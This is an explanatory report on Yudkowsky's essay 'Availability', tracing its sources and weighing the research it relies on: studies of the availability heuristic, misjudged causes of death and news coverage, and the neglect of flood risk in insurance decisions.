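# Yudkowsky's "Availability" and the misjudgement of catastrophic risk

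## What the essay says and where it came from

"Availability" is a short essay on why people misjudge how likely things are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), posted it on 6 September 2007 on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. It later became part of his book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Yudkowsky (2007) moves from experiments on causes of death to news reporting, flood insurance and dams, and concludes that memory is a poor guide to probability. Nearly all the evidence comes from psychologists and geographers of the 1960s and 1970s, and much of the wording comes from a book chapter he had drafted the year before.

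### Judging by what comes to mind

In the psychology of judgement, a heuristic is a method of thought that quickly gives a good approximate answer in many cases, and a bias is a systematic error that the same method produces in other cases. Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) uses these definitions, which are the usual ones.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed it in *Availability* (1973), a paper with the same main title as the essay, and tested it in ten studies. For instance, someone may estimate the divorce rate in a town by recalling divorces among acquaintances. This is often sensible, because people generally recall common things faster than rare ones. It fails when something other than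 frequency makes a thing easy to recall. This report calls the resulting error "availability bias".

Yudkowsky's definition in the essay mentions only examples of the event, but Tversky and Kahneman's is broader. Under theirs, people can rely on their sense of how easily they could recall examples, without recalling any. In one of the studies, students had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could build from nine letters. Across sixteen such puzzles, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the number of words that students produced in two minutes. The definition also covers imagination. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event seems unique, people try to construct a story that leads to it, and deem it impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind.

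In the best-known demonstration, people judge whether R is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Words that begin with R ("rope") come to mind more easily than words with R in third place ("park"), but R is more common in third place in words of three letters or more. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, all of which are more common in third place. Of these people, 105 favoured the first position for a majority of the five letters, and 47 favoured the third. Most people also got R itself wrong. The median estimate was that each letter appears first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in a variant of the experiment.

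The result went into almost every textbook of cognitive psychology, but hardly anyone tried to repeat it. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) did so in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, using thirteen letters in German and comparing the first position with the second. They first measured ease of recall, which Tversky and Kahneman had assumed without measuring it in the letter study. One group of students had ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in a given position, and another group had to call out one such word as fast as they could. By either measure, first-position words generally came more easily. People who judge by ease of recall should therefore rate the first position as more common for nearly every letter.

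Across three studies with 581 students, estimates of how often each letter comes first rather than second in a word followed the letters' real rank order. Students overestimated low proportions and underestimated high ones, which moved their estimates towards 50 per cent. R is a good test because, counting only the first two positions, it comes first only about 20 per cent of the time in German. In the second study, where each student judged one letter, the median estimate for R did not rise above 50 per cent. Having students produce words immediately before estimating should have encouraged them to rely on recall, but it raised the estimates only slightly and did not change their order.

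The choice of letters may be part of the explanation. Lopes and Oden pointed out in 1991 that Tversky and Kahneman's five consonants are atypical, since 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first position. Someone who knew only that consonants tend to come first would get all five wrong without recalling a single word. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested that account too, and it fitted their data less well than the idea that people keep a rough tally for each letter. They also cite English data from Peter White, who added five consonants that are more common in first position. White's respondents judged all five of those correctly, as well as N, V and R.

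The retest undermines the use of the letter experiment as proof that people judge frequency by ease of recall, but it does not quite overturn the 1973 result. It used another language and another letter position, it covered only two of many possible ways of measuring ease, and Sedlmeier and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure why their findings differ. A less famous study in the same 1973 paper is better evidence, because it shows recall and judgement going wrong together and the selection of letters cannot be to blame. Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names, in which 19 very famous people of one sex were mixed with 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners who had to write down the names recalled on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the rest. Of the 99 listeners who had to say which sex was more numerous, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous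 names.

The wider dispute began before the retest. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, had answered earlier criticism from Gigerenzer by insisting that judgements of frequency do show large and systematic biases. Risks matter more to the essay than letters do, and availability has held up better for risks. When Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, asked people which of two risks kills more people a year, recall of examples accounted for the choices about as well as a rough tally did.

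### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky does not number the steps of his argument, but in the book's text, online as Read the Sequences' *Availability*, there are five.

1. People judge how frequent or probable an event is by how easily they can think of examples.

2. Reporting skews the examples they can think of. Yudkowsky cites two studies of the late 1970s in which people ranked homicide above suicide as a cause of death, when suicide was twice as common, and in which such errors went along with newspaper coverage. He calls the filtering "selective reporting" and thinks it has become much stronger. Our ancestors saw most things themselves or heard of them from a witness, whereas a story on the internet may have passed through six bloggers, each of whom chose what to pass on. Hence people hear constantly about Bill Gates, who is one person among more than six billion, and rarely hear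 from the 19 per cent of humanity who then lived on less than a dollar a day.

3. Nobody can recall an event that has never happened, so people treat its probability as zero. Yudkowsky's name for this is "absurdity bias". His example is the refusal of flood insurance, even at a heavily subsidised price, when there has been no recent flood.

4. Where people have experienced small hazards, they take those as the upper limit on what can happen. A wise person would reason from small floods to the possibility of a large one.

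5. A society that has protected itself against small hazards therefore neglects large ones. Once dams and levees have put an end to the regular minor floods, people build on the flood plain, and the rare major flood does so much more damage that the yearly average goes up. A society that still suffers minor floods makes a similar mistake, because it guards against those and nothing bigger.

The first two steps of the argument explain that people overrate whatever the news covers because they see too many examples of the wrong kind. From the third step on, the problem is a lack of examples, which leads people to underrate what they have not lived through. These last three steps do not depend on selective reporting and would apply just as well to a village without newspapers. Yudkowsky offers no remedy for either error.

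### From chapter to blog post to book

The chapter was drafted before the essay but printed after it. In *Two draft papers*, an email sent to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) announced drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was preparing. One was about artificial intelligence. The other was an introduction to research on heuristics and biases, and Yudkowsky advised anyone reading both to start with it. By the draft of 31 August, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) had a section on availability that is nearly word for word section 5.2 of the published chapter. Between then and 2008 he made small wording changes ("people" who fail to extrapolate became "most people") and added a footnote about an ancient volcanic eruption.

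Yudkowsky published the blog post a year after that draft, in a busy week. In August 2007 he had decided to publish one post a day, partly as a cure for slow writing. He kept this up until May 2009, according to his page on *Overcoming Bias*. He meant the posts to be raw material for a book. In *Why I'm Blooking*, he says that he watched the clock and tried to finish each post within an hour, or within three, and that in late August he also had two talks to prepare for a conference on 8 and 9 September. "Availability" went up two days before the conference. Reworking a section he had already researched would have suited that schedule, though he does not give this as his reason. He had also posted a companion piece, "Making History Available", on 31 August, which LessWrong's *Availability Heuristic* lists beside the essay.

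Yudkowsky moved his posts to the community site LessWrong in 2009. The book followed in March 2015, as an electronic edition of around 340 posts that MIRI's *Rationality* (2015) describes as "cleaned up, organized, and collected together". "Availability" belongs to its opening sequence, "Predictably Wrong". MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* (2018) reports that the editors had "substantially reorganized and rewritten" this sequence for the December 2018 edition to help new readers.

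The essay itself also changed at some point, because LessWrong labels the 2007 comments as responses to a previous version. One reader quoted the sentence about accidents and disease, another quoted the one about subsidised flood insurance, several argued over homicide and suicide, and Hanson asked how dams could increase average damage. So all four points were in the original post. It is unclear whether the passages on bloggers, Bill Gates and absurdity bias were there too, because none of the early commenters mentioned them.

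### What Yudkowsky added and left out

The current version of the essay and section 5.2 of the chapter have the same basic structure: the definition, the two studies of causes of death, the flood insurance, the dams, and the contrast between societies with and without regular small floods. Several sentences are almost identical. But the chapter opens with the letter R experiment, which the essay omits, so the German retest weakens one of the chapter's illustrations but none of the essay's examples.

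Most of the new material in the essay is about reporting. The chapter has a single sentence on newspapers, which gives the correlation between coverage and error. Yudkowsky adds that this correlation doesn't establish which causes the other. Murders may be memorable because papers report them, or papers may report them because they are vivid and therefore memorable anyway. He argues that an availability bias is involved either way. The ancestral tribe, the six bloggers, Bill Gates and the world's poor are similar additions, written for blog readers. Absurdity bias is also new, at least as a name. Tversky and Kahneman came close to the idea in 1973, in a closing discussion they described as speculation.

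Yudkowsky also changed the homicide example. In the chapter, people wrongly rank homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer, while in the essay they wrongly rank it above suicide. He dropped the qualification that people do know in general terms which risks kill many and which kill few. He also dropped the generalisation that when people put numbers on risks, they severely overestimate the rare causes of death and severely underestimate the common ones.

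The chapter and the book's version of the essay both quote a remark that people on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience". The chapter correctly credits it to the geographer Robert Kates, writing in 1962, but the book credits it to a 1993 article on insurance by Howard Kunreuther and two co-authors. Tversky and Kahneman had quoted the same words from page 140 of Kates's monograph twenty years before the insurance article appeared.

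The largest omission from the essay is the closing sentence of Section 5.2, on human extinction, a risk that people may underestimate because humanity has never experienced it. Yudkowsky instead ends the essay with the flood plain example and a general remark about memory, so someone reading it on the blog in 2007 could not have told that he had first assembled this evidence for a book about catastrophic risks.

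## Causes of death, the news and memory

Yudkowsky's case against the news rests on two studies by a group of psychologists in Eugene, Oregon. In 1978 the group reported how well people know what kills Americans. A year later two of its members, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, compared newspaper coverage of deaths with the actual number of deaths. Yudkowsky's argument depends on both findings, and also on people misjudging the causes of death because of what they read.

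### Forty-one ways to die

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) listed 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to broad categories such as "all accidents" and "all disease". They showed 106 pairs of these causes to 111 students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members they believed to be among the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year and estimated how many times more likely it was.

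The students chose correctly 71 per cent of the time and the League members 77 per cent. Most people got a pair right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but below that ratio they often did badly. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents together, yet only 20 per cent of the students knew that strokes killed more. Most students thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about twenty times as many. About seven in ten people in each group wrongly thought that homicide killed more people than suicide.

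In a separate experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, Lichtenstein and colleagues told 40 of them that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some results from the motor-accident group. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few extreme guesses. The last column compares each estimate with a curve fitted to the whole list, so a figure above 1 means the students gave that cause a higher estimate than they generally gave causes of the same frequency.

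| Cause | Real deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate relative to the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 0.75 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.77 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 1.42 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.32 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |

The estimates were 80,779 for disease and 86,537 for accidents, a ratio of about 0.9 to 1. The real ratio was 15.4 to 1. For homicide and suicide, the estimates were 8,441 and 6,675, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, while the real ratio was 0.77 to 1.

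By that last figure, suicide was 1.3 times as frequent as homicide, whereas Yudkowsky's essay gives a ratio of two. The homicide rate rose from 7.3 per 100,000 people in 1968 to 9.4 in 1973, so using an earlier year would bring the ratio closer to his. But with the study's suicide rate of 12 per 100,000, even the 1968 homicide rate gives only about 1.6, and a ratio of two would need a homicide rate of 6. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that official records miss some suicides, which would raise the true ratio a little. The essay is therefore right about the direction of the error but wrong about its size. The size matters because people did badly on many pairs with ratios in the range that includes 1.3, whatever the newspapers had printed about them.

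The table also shows that the students underestimated homicide, which would surprise anyone who knows this study only from summaries. They put it at less than half the real number, and their estimate for homicide was higher than for suicide only because they underestimated suicide by even more.

### Two errors, one of which may be noise

Lichtenstein and colleagues distinguished two errors. In the first, which they called the primary bias, people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. The motor-accident group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year. In the secondary bias, which remains after allowing for the first, people judge some causes to be much more common than others that kill about as many people. Tornadoes and lightning, for example, killed similar numbers of people, but the average estimate for tornadoes was five times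 as high.

Guesswork can produce this flattening even if people have no bias towards particular causes. Someone who knows only some of the death tolls might guess the rest at random from the plausible range. Their guess for botulism will nearly always be too high, because few plausible numbers lie below the true figure, and their guess for heart disease will nearly always be too low. Averaged over many people, estimates will therefore be too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, an effect known as regression towards the mean. If estimates and real figures have the same spread and correlate at *r*, then for a cause that lies a distance *d* from the mean, the average estimate will lie only *r* × *d* from it. The typical student in the motor-accident group had a correlation of 0.66 (on a logarithmic scale), which would shrink distances by about a third if the spreads were equal.

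In 2005, Hertwig and colleagues used their own German data to check whether people really inflate rare risks. If people do, the pattern should be the same whether estimates are predicted from real frequencies or the other way round. When the researchers predicted estimates from real frequencies, they found the familiar pattern, in which people seem to overestimate rare risks and underestimate common ones. When they predicted real frequencies from estimates, the pattern reversed. Noise in the estimates produces this kind of reversal. The two curves were not perfect mirror images, so noise may not explain everything, but it explains a good deal. From the scatter of the estimates alone, Hertwig and colleagues could also predict how many people would choose the wrong cause in each of the 106 pairs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the results.

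Lichtenstein and colleagues had offered several explanations of the flattening, one of them based on availability. If people recall about the same number of examples for every cause, common or rare, their estimates will be too similar. Hertwig and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people to list deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances. People recalled far more deaths from the common causes, contrary to the assumption, and the number recalled for each cause had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the real toll.

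Random error cannot explain the secondary bias so easily, because independent guesses would not go wrong in the same places. The two groups of students had received different starting figures, yet their deviations from the curve correlated at 0.91. If the news distorts people's sense of how common each cause of death is, the effect should appear in these shared deviations.

News coverage may not be the only reason people misjudge how common different causes of death are. Students are young, so they may know people who died in car crashes but few who died of strokes. Many people have asthma and survive it, so asthma may remind people of someone with an inhaler rather than a death. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised both possibilities, along with news coverage and the vividness of some deaths, but could not clearly separate these explanations with their data.

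### Telling people about the bias

If vivid examples and news reports cause the errors, a warning might help people avoid them. Lichtenstein and colleagues tested this twice. In the first test, they gave a new group of 30 students 31 of the pairs, including 21 that people had previously got badly wrong. They told the students that people tend to judge by what they can imagine, remember or have read about, described which causes of death this leads people to overestimate or underestimate, and asked them not to be swayed. Another 22 students got no warning. The warned students gave the most accurate answers on 10 pairs, the unwarned students on 12, and the students from the original experiment on 9.

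The second attempt made the task much easier. Students saw 19 pairs, each with the average answer from the first experiment, learned that all these answers were badly wrong, and tried to improve on them. Among students who also received the explanation of the bias, 53.8 per cent of answers were improvements, compared with 52.4 per cent among those who did not.

The groups were small, but neither attempt showed any sign of a benefit. One explanation is that availability bias is hard to correct, and that knowing about it does not give people the facts they lack. Another, which Lichtenstein and colleagues did not consider, is that the warning was wrong about the cause. If people's errors did not come from the news, discounting the news would not reduce them.

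### How far coverage departs from the death toll

The news is a poor guide to what people die of. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through their local daily, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, for every other month of 1975 and counted 278 reported deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide. In the same 184 days, the paper reported no deaths from diabetes, breast cancer or 17 other causes on their list. Combs and Slovic extended the work to a second newspaper and found the same slant.

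The essay needs a connection between this slant and people's errors. Yudkowsky cites two correlations from Combs and Slovic, 0.85 and 0.89, between misjudged frequencies and skewed reporting in two newspapers. He does not say whether they held true frequency constant. This matters a lot because common causes of death tend to get both more coverage and higher estimates, so coverage and estimates would rise together to some extent even if everyone were perfectly informed.

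In 1978, Lichtenstein and colleagues compared the number of deaths the *Register-Guard* reported from each cause with the secondary bias, which is the error left in people's estimates after removing the effect of true frequency. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups of students. The association accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors, and it comes from one newspaper in one town. It was also less consistent than it appears from the figures in the essay. When the researchers tried to explain the errors in the paired comparisons, the newspaper count was not a reliable predictor in both groups. The reliable predictors were how often people felt they had heard of deaths from a cause in the media, how many victims they had known personally, and how often the condition is fatal.

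Recent coverage is just as lopsided. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. The 15 causes it covers accounted for 76 per cent of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of the deaths studied but received 7 per cent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, and its share of coverage in the *New York Times* was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. The three outlets differed surprisingly little despite their different politics.

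The imbalance extends beyond a single year. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* describes a 2025 study by Isch of how major American newspapers covered fourteen risks from 1999 to 2020. There were 323 deaths from heart disease for every newspaper mention of it, while homicide received about a hundred times as many mentions per death. According to Our World in Data, Isch also found that changes in death rates explain only a tiny part of the changes in coverage.

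The first version of the Our World in Data analysis, from 2019, drew on a project by Owen Shen and fellow students on a data science course at the University of California, San Diego. They set out to repeat the work of Combs and Slovic with newer data, and Shen introduced the result as a follow-up to the study in Yudkowsky's "Availability". According to the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), they compared official death statistics, Google searches, and mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* for the ten leading causes of death plus terrorism, homicide and drug overdoses. Kidney disease was the most neglected cause in the press. In an article on the findings, Nieman Lab (2019) asked how much a minute-by-minute news feed could possibly report about it.

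Selective reporting is therefore large and persistent, but these counts don't measure what readers believe. Our World in Data uses opinion polls for that. In one American survey, a third of the people who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with a tenth of those who rarely followed it. The news may not have caused this difference, because people who live with more crime have good reason both to worry and to read about it. Being worried about crime is also different from believing that murder kills more people than diabetes.

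### Do people's estimates follow the news?

The main challenge to the essay's second step comes from *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), by the psychologist Thorsten Pachur. Pachur points out that Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death more than undramatic ones. They only noticed that the causes above the curve seemed sensational and those below it undramatic. Textbooks have repeated their conclusion ever since.

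Pachur screened 816 articles for repetitions of the study and found two that had collected both estimates and a measure of media coverage: the German study by Hertwig and colleagues, with 45 people, and a 2012 Swiss study by Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, with 85. In each of these datasets and the original one from 74 students in Oregon, he ranked the causes of death by real frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates. He counted a cause as over-reported if it ranked higher by media coverage than by real frequency, and as overestimated if it ranked higher by people's estimates than by real frequency. He then tested whether the 22 causes he classed as dramatic moved up from their real rank more than the 17 he classed as undramatic.

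He reports his results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not, so values well above 1 favour the effect and values near 0 count against it. For media coverage, the three datasets combined gave a factor of more than 2,400. For people's estimates they gave 0.137, which means the data are about seven times more probable if drama makes no difference. Only the original Oregon data showed the effect on estimates, with a moderate factor of 8.2. The German and Swiss data each gave 0.217.

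The German study doesn't support the essay's own example either. The median estimates were 1,000 deaths a year for homicide and 1,603 for suicide, so people ranked the two correctly. They still greatly underestimated suicide, which killed 11,670 Germans a year, compared with 800 for homicide. However, that wide gap made the two much easier to rank than they were in Oregon.

Pachur tested how well media coverage and the number of deaths people knew of in their own social circle predicted their estimates, after allowing for real frequency. The Bayes factor was 0.17 for media coverage, which is evidence against it as a predictor, and 119.77 for deaths in the social circle, which is evidence in favour. People's memories of their own circle were also not noticeably slanted towards dramatic deaths.

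This fits what Hertwig and colleagues had found when they compared four accounts of how people judge which of two risks is more frequent. In the first, people count the cases they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. In the second, they go by how familiar the risk's name is, which Hertwig and colleagues measured first by counting mentions in German newspapers and later by how quickly people recognised the name. In the third, people keep a rough mental tally of each risk, with the extremes pulled towards the middle. In the fourth, they know only the average frequency for a whole category, such as diseases or natural hazards. Predictions from recall and from the rough tally typically missed the actual percentages of people choosing each risk by about 20 percentage points, compared with 27 for familiarity and 29 for categories. Familiarity is the account closest to Yudkowsky's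 description of a reader heavily exposed to news, and it predicted well only when people chose between types of cancer.

### How much weight Pachur's result can bear

Three datasets are not many, and two of them come from overlapping teams that include Pachur. He found eight further datasets with estimates but no measure of media coverage. When he added them, the evidence became inconclusive, with a factor of 0.4 for his two classes of death and 0.67 when he used 250 people's ratings of how dramatic each cause was. The ratings showed a small positive effect, whose 95 per cent interval just excluded zero. "No good evidence of a sizeable effect" is therefore a safer summary than "no effect", although the phrase "unbiased minds" in Pachur's title suggests a stronger conclusion.

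Pachur also worked with group averages, since the individual answers from Oregon no longer exist. Averages can hide people whose estimates do follow the news, though in the German and Swiss studies the analysis of individuals had supported the same conclusion. He also compared ranks, which miss any error that leaves the order of the causes unchanged, such as everyone doubling their estimate of homicide deaths without moving homicide past its neighbours. He replies that ranks were sensitive enough to detect the effect in the Oregon data, which is fair, but they could still miss a smaller effect.

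The sorting of deaths into dramatic and undramatic is also awkward. Pachur took it from remarks by the Oregon group, some of them made after the group had seen its results. For instance, the group called botulism and tornadoes sensational while discussing why people had overestimated them. This way of sorting should make the effect easier to find in the Oregon data, so it hardly explains why the effect is missing elsewhere. The independent ratings also gave much the same results. Suicide fell into neither class, so the comparison of the two classes does not cover the pair of causes that Yudkowsky chose.

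Most people have no personal examples of most risks. When Hertwig and colleagues asked students about a wide range of cancers and infections, the students recalled more cases of one disease than the other among people they knew in only 24 per cent of the pairs, on average. They must have judged the other pairs some other way. Few people know anyone who died in a tornado or a terrorist attack, so the news may supply nearly all their examples of such deaths. Pachur did not analyse these causes separately.

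The first step of the essay's claim survives better than the second. People may well judge how common a cause of death is by the examples they can recall, although a rough tally would explain their choices about equally well. The news certainly gives them a distorted set of examples, but the evidence that they base their estimates on that set comes mainly from Oregon in the 1970s and has not held up well since. Pachur suggests that people keep track of where an example came from and give less weight to those they know only from the media. For the common causes of death, at least, modern readers seem to rely on much the same sources as the ancestors Yudkowsky contrasts them with.

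## Disasters that have not happened yet

The last three steps of Yudkowsky's argument concern disasters that people have not experienced, and nearly all his evidence for these steps comes from river floods.

### Absurdity bias

In another post of September 2007, Yudkowsky describes the habit of dismissing a claim because it is so unlike what normally happens. The habit is often reasonable, since someone who hears that an egg has unscrambled itself does not need to investigate. He argues that it becomes a bias in three situations. People may know a law of nature that overrides appearances, such as the physics that makes a helium balloon rise. They may have statistics or other abstract evidence but ignore it because the conclusion looks silly. Or the world may be changing so much that what looks normal now is no guide, which Yudkowsky believes is true of any forecast fifty years ahead. He adds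 that over the last few centuries people would have forecast better by admitting ignorance than by dismissing ideas as absurd. This is hard to accept, because he counts the absurd-looking things that happened and leaves out the many that never did.

"Availability" uses the term "absurdity bias" only for the habit of giving unseen events a probability of zero. Floods are a good example of ignored statistics, since Yudkowsky notes that their probabilities are "still fairly calculable", but they are a weaker example of absurdity. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives a clearer one, a man who rejects evolution without further thought because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans. Hardly anyone dismisses floods that way. A homeowner can believe that a flood is possible and still not buy insurance, so the lack of insurance is weak evidence that people put the probability at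 zero.

### What thirty quiet years prove

A "hundred-year flood" has a 1 per cent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. If the years are independent, the chance that a resident sees no such flood in 30 years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74 per cent. Pielke (1999), in *Nine Fallacies of Floods*, gives the corresponding 26 per cent chance of at least one. He quotes a Midwestern mayor who had believed, after a flood in 1965, that the town was safe for another hundred years.

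| Chance of a flood each year | Chance of 30 years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% |
| 3% | 40% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

Thirty years without a flood are good evidence against floods that come about every ten years, but very little evidence against floods that come about every hundred. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 1 per cent or zero. After 30 years without one, they should be only 57 per cent confident that the chance is zero.

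The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event whose yearly probability is completely unknown. If every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible at the start, then after *n* years without the event, the chance of it happening next year is 1/(*n* + 2). After 30 years, that is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. The yearly chance could be higher than this without making 30 quiet years surprising. At 9.5 per cent a year, 30 quiet years would occur only one time in twenty, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly chance is about 10 per cent.

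Few places flood every other year, so Laplace's starting assumption is too pessimistic for most houses, and 3 per cent is probably too high. Records from similar rivers would give a better figure. Asking the neighbours would not help much, because they have all been watching the same river. Even official figures can rest on short records. After two years of major flooding on the Salt River in Phoenix, Arizona, officials reclassified the hundred-year flood there as a fifty-year flood.

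### Why people overrate botulism and ignore floods

The Oregon students overestimated rare causes of death, yet Yudkowsky says that people ignore rare disasters. Both can be true because people learn about the two kinds of risk in different ways. The students saw "botulism" on a printed list, which brought it to mind, and because they were guessing, their estimates for rare causes came out too high. A family living beside a river has no such list and may have only its own years without a flood to judge by.

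Gambling experiments show that people choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave two groups of students the same six choices. One group read the odds. The other learned them by pressing buttons on a screen, which drew one outcome per press, as many times as they liked before choosing. In one choice, which resembled buying insurance, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had sampled.

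The students typically made about 15 draws, split between the two options. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 such choices by more than 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between the groups. Some of the difference remained even when people saw outcomes in nearly their true proportions, but how much depended on the kind of gamble.

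People therefore tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from their own experience. A riverside family could remember the last 30 years perfectly and still neglect the hundred-year flood. But in the United States, people who buy homes on the hundred-year flood plain receive written notice of this. The gambling experiments do not explain why so many of them then act as if they had only their own experience to go on.

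*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing neglect of what is out of sight. Students saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named types of problem and a category for all others, and divided 100 failures among them. Another group saw the diagram without the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Those students should have raised the share of "all other problems" from about 8 per cent to 47 per cent, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Everyone in the experiment must have heard of ignition trouble, so they were neglecting causes they knew about, though they still gave those causes some weight. This supports a milder version of Yudkowsky's third step, in which people give too little weight to whatever is not in front of them.

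### Prisoners of their experience

Yudkowsky's evidence about floods depends heavily on a quotation from Robert Kates. Yudkowsky presents it as a single passage with ellipses, but page numbers given by Slovic and colleagues show that it combines two passages. The remark that people cannot imagine floods that have never occurred is on page 92 of Kates's monograph, almost fifty pages before the lines about people being prisoners of their experience and about recent floods setting an upper limit on the losses they worry about.

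Neither passage appears in the article that the book's version of the essay credits. That article, *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* by Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), is a study of how insurers set prices, and it does not cite Kates. The researchers asked underwriters to price a policy against a leak from an underground storage tank, with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, which is an expected loss of $10,000. Underwriters asked for $17,500 on average when they knew the probability and the size of the loss, and $32,300 when both were uncertain. Professionals with little past experience of a danger charged more for it, so people do not always treat a risk as negligible when they have little record of it.

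Kates did his main fieldwork in LaFollette, Tennessee, a town that had flooded badly in 1950. Most of the people he interviewed there saw that flood as one of a series rather than a freak event. How long they had lived there made no clear difference to whether they expected another. Some denied the danger altogether, but the typical resident expected more floods of the kind the town had already had. This fits the fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument, that people treat the small hazards they have experienced as the limit of what can happen, better than it fits the third. Engineers also had trouble estimating large floods. According to Travis, in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)*, one estimate of the thousand-year flood on the local creek was about one and a half times another source's estimate of the maximum probable flood.

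Precautions also lapsed. Several shopkeepers told Kates's interviewers that they had stocked sandbags after the flood, later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and no longer knew where the bags were.

### Insurance after a flood

American insurance records show the same fading on a national scale. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so owners who want flood cover buy a separate policy each year, mostly through the federal National Flood Insurance Program. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked these policies by community for 18 years, during which 92 per cent of the counties in his data had at least one flood serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. After such a flood, the share of homeowners with flood insurance rose by up to 9 per cent and then declined steadily, until after nine years he could find no effect.

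Prices cannot explain this, because a flood does not change a homeowner's premium. New information doesn't explain it well either, since most communities have decades of flood records and one more flood adds little to them. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who used all 50 years of records, the changes in their beliefs did not match insurance sales, but they did match in a model that gave recent floods more weight.

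This looks like availability bias, and Gallagher accepts that as one possible explanation, but migration is another. If newcomers know only about the floods since they arrived, take-up will fall as they replace people who lived through the disaster, even if nobody forgets it. Take-up did return to normal faster where the population was growing, and a model based on county migration rates could reproduce the decline. Gallagher could not see which policies lapsed because the owner had moved, so he could not separate the two explanations.

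He also found an effect in towns that had stayed dry. Where they shared a local television market with a flooded town, take-up rose by a third as much as in the flooded town, and the rise lasted six years. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference, and neither did having a similar flood history to the flooded town, which should matter to viewers judging their own risk. This is better evidence for the essay's claim about the news than anything in the studies of causes of death, because people acted on distant events that they probably saw on television. The effect of newer media may be less simple. Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal dynamics of social media impact on flood insurance take-up*, found that the link between social media activity and take-up varied with its timing relative to floods.

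One of Gallagher's findings does not support the essay. If people took the size of past floods as a limit on future losses, more of them should have bought insurance after costlier floods. Take-up rose equally after expensive and inexpensive ones. This tests the fourth step only indirectly, since he counted policies and not how much cover people bought, but a better test is hard to find.

Later studies confirm that insurance take-up rises and then falls after a flood, but disagree about how long the rise lasts. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, looked at places where insurance is voluntary and found a 7 per cent rise in the year after a disaster, which was gone after five years. A flood had a much larger effect if there had been another the year before. Ortega, in *Learning from experience*, examined a single large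 storm and found that the increase disappeared within three years inside the official flood zone but persisted just outside it. People outside the zone may have learned something from the storm that the maps had not shown, which would be ordinary learning rather than bias.

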